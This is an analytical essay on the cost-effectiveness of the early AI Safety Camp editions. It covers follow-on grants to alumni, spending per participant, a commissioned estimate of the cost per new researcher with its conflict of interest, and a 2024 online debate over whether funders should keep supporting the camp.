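
The Fund also supported several people from the early camps directly. In May 2021 it reported a grant of $3,273 to David Reber, who planned to build a working version of Michael Cohen's pessimistic agent at the camp. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager at the Fund, had mixed feelings about the project but supported it, mainly because he trusted Cohen's judgement and thought Reber would learn from the work.

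This is probably the $3,000 that the organisers list as a follow-on grant for the 2021 team on pessimistic agents. If so, Reber applied for the money before or during the camp, and the grant doesn't show that a funder was impressed by the team's results.

The organisers also seem to have missed a larger grant for the same project. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported that Reber had stopped working with Cohen and that the Fund was paying James Bernardi $28,320 to take over for eight months. He is almost certainly the Jamie Bernardi on the camp team. Adding his grant would raise the total for early-edition projects from $324,000 to about $352,000.

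Two other grants went to people from the 2020 camp. JJ Hepburn, who had helped organise it, received $25,000 to continue advising newcomers to the field one to one. Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent research. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant to Shimi, praised Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, which was also his camp team's subject. Gleave also cited Shimi's PhD and his weekly conversations with Hubinger, who stayed out of the decision, but didn't mention the camp.

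The four grants total about $117,000, more than the Fund gave the camp itself that year. The Fund's managers thought some early alumni were worth funding, but for reasons that had little to do with what those alumni had learned at the camp.

### What each place cost

The camp's recorded spending was low in every edition.

| Edition | Spent | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
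| AISC1 | €11,572 | 20 | €579 |
| AISC2 | €14,762 | 27 | €547 |
| AISC3 | €20,986 | 28 | €750 |
| AISC4 | $11,162 | 24 | $465 |
| AISC5 | $10,191 | 22 | $463 |

With 21 participants, the number implied by the organisers' 2018 report, the Las Palmas figure falls to €551. At the exchange rate of spring 2019, the five editions together cost about $75,000, or roughly $620 per participant. The online camps cost less than the residential ones, but the saving was limited because a hostel and ten days of food had not cost much.

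These totals are low mainly because almost nobody was paid. Linsefors and her co-organisers described themselves as "a bunch of international volunteers", and participants gave roughly 100 hours each. In their August 2019 application, the organisers named the time of participants, organisers and advisors as the camp's main direct cost. Advisors probably gave the least time, since the founders' plan asked them for only 6 to 12 hours per team.

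Nobody seems to have recorded how long the volunteers worked, but a later budget gives an idea of what their time would have cost. In January 2024 the organisers proposed a minimal online camp with two organisers, each paid $7,000 a month for four months. Salaries would come to $56,000, and software and other expenses to $2,000.

Gleave gave a possible price for participants' time in the May 2021 report. He wrote that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour from a typical junior AI safety researcher for $50, slightly in favour at $100, and inclined to refuse at $200.

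### From places to researchers

Calculating the cost of each new researcher from the cost of a place requires an estimate of the share of participants who became researchers because of the camp. Arb Research's estimate of 7.9% is the only one based on tracking individuals. At that rate, the 22 participants of 2021 would have produced 1.7 new researchers.

| What one counts for the 2021 camp | Total | Per participant | Per new researcher |
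|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded spending | $10,191 | $463 | $5,900 |
| Plus eight months of organisers' work at $7,000 | $66,191 | $3,009 | $38,000 |
| Plus 100 hours from each participant at $50 | $176,191 | $8,009 | $101,000 |

The last row is probably too high. Gleave was pricing the time of people already doing AI safety research, while many participants gave up evenings they would not otherwise have spent on it. They also learned things and sometimes produced useful work in those hours. If their time is valued at $20 an hour, the figure falls to about $63,000. The middle row is uncertain too, because five volunteers sharing the work in 2021 may have needed more or less time than two experienced organisers would in 2024.

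The share of participants who became researchers is just as uncertain. It is based on eight people out of 101, which is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 15%. That range puts the cost in the first row between about $3,100 and $11,300, without accounting for mistakes about who would have entered the field anyway.

#### The commissioned estimate

In their January 2024 appeal, Remmelt and Linsefors reported a much-quoted preliminary result from the assessment they had commissioned from Arb Research: the camp created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

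That range doesn't fit the early camps very well. If 7.9% of participants become researchers, it implies spending of about $950 to $2,400 per participant, more than any of the first five editions spent. The estimate may include more expensive later camps or use a stricter count of researchers. It also counts only funding and leaves out unpaid work. A donor might reasonably ignore work that others give for free, but this means the estimate doesn't measure the full cost to the field.

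At the organisers' rates, the Fund's $85,000 should have produced between three and seven new researchers. The same sum would have paid for eight camps at the cost of the 2021 camp, with about 180 participants in total. If 7.9% of them had become researchers, that would have been around 14 people. The gap between seven and 14 shows how much the early camps relied on free labour. There were not enough volunteers to run eight more camps at that price.

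Even $30,000, which equals six months of Shimi's grant, would be cheap for a researcher who stays in the field for ten years. The camp is worse value if it mostly helps people enter the field sooner, which Gleave suspected was the usual effect when the Fund paid for someone's PhD. If the camp brings a career forward by one year, the $12,000 to $30,000 buys one extra year of research, and the researcher's salary is an additional cost.

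#### Who paid for the estimate

The organisers paid Arb, and its directors, Leech and Yagudin, were both camp alumni. Ellen acknowledged the problem and said that Leech had deliberately left the work to Holton. Ellen and Linsefors had also asked Arb on an introductory call for neutral research. Ellen still thought people should take the result "with a grain of salt".

In the discussion of the appeal, one commenter doubted that good intentions were enough, because evaluators rarely make strong public criticisms of whoever pays them. Linsefors answered that the commission was a one-off and the camp was unlikely to pay Arb again, whatever it found. The commenter replied that people feel indebted to a client anyway, and that Arb would keep dealing with the same small community and need other clients. Ellen largely agreed.

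Any such bias would most likely affect judgement calls, such as whether a particular participant would have become a researcher without the camp. Counting two or three doubtful cases as successes would change the estimated cost per researcher considerably. The error would probably make the camp look cheaper than it was, so the upper end of the range is safer to use.

### The 2024 dispute over funding

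Thomas Kwa's criticism of the later camps' papers started much of the argument. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing to fund the camp. He asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp, and suggested several possible reasons himself.

Habryka then explained why he had recommended against a grant. He had assessed the project leads for an upcoming camp, which he thought was the 2023 one, and almost none of their research plans excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. The project leads seemed clearly worse to him than those in earlier years, so he didn't think the record of past camps was a good guide to the next one.

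He added that he felt "pretty good" about the Fund's earlier grants to the camp. This comment bears more directly on 2018–2021 than any other in the dispute, because he had studied the early camps as a funder and was by then willing to turn the organisers down. But it isn't new evidence, since his good opinion presumably rests on the same conversations and survey that had persuaded him in 2021.

#### Mentors and rival programs

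Kwa thought that the best newcomers would now go to MATS, and that the camp might be wasting scarce mentors. Linsefors replied that MATS could take only the strongest applicants and the best-known mentors, leaving hundreds of people worth training and dozens who would be happy to lead a project. The camp found project leads through an open application, so it wasn't competing for the same mentors, and some of its participants went on to MATS.

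This argument is about a field that had changed since the early camps. In 2021 Habryka had found few similar events, so a talented newcomer was less likely to be giving up something better. The weakness in mentoring, however, existed from the start, as Habryka's reports and the participants' scores show. Bushnaq cited this weakness in the camp's defence. He thought that only the 2022 edition had had many established mentors, and that alumni of the other editions praised the camp anyway.

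#### An organiser's judgement

Kwa also questioned whether Ellen could tell good research from bad. Readers had dismissed some of Ellen's posts as crankery, including some on the argument that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence under control. Another commenter called Kwa's criticism an obnoxious personal attack. Kwa answered that the ability to recognise good research was directly relevant to the job. Ellen defended the argument but apologised for sharing posts too unpolished to guide readers through it.

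Linsefors pointed out that she and Ellen chose projects separately and that she had chosen most of the projects in the latest edition. Bushnaq said that Ellen had been posting similar things in 2022, when the program was "still fantastic". The criticism hardly applies to the first five editions, because participants chose their own topics and Ellen was never more than one of several organisers.

#### Low cost and part-time places

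Hobbhahn thought funders should keep the camp going because it was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, even if it achieved less. He said he had done no research on this, so the ratio is only a guess. His point about cost applies at least as well to the early camps, which had no salaried organisers.

He also valued the camp's online, part-time format because it made joining easier for people who could not leave a job or move to another city for a few months. That benefit mostly began in 2021, because every earlier edition required about ten days of full-time work.

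#### A few exceptional people

If a few people do most of the valuable research, as Kwa believes, a funder should care about the total value of the work rather than the number of people doing it. This is also an objection to measuring cost per researcher. Linsefors accepted that having no very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp.

Suppose a funder spends $200,000 and gets ten new researchers. Nine of them produce one unit of useful work each and the tenth produces 91. The funder has paid $20,000 per researcher and $2,000 per unit of work. If the tenth person would have entered the field anyway, the cost per researcher rises only to about $22,000, but the cost per unit rises elevenfold, also to about $22,000. The average cost per researcher therefore barely reflects the most important fact, which is whether the funding brought in the most productive person.

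The exceptional alumni whom defenders named in 2024 mostly attended later camps. Bushnaq estimated that four of the six people on his team at Apollo were alumni, but he did not separate them by edition. For 2018–2021, the answer depends on a handful of people such as Leech, Kulveit and Bernardi. Leech gives the camp much of the credit for his move into the field, but Kulveit was hardly a newcomer, since he helped to run the camp he attended.
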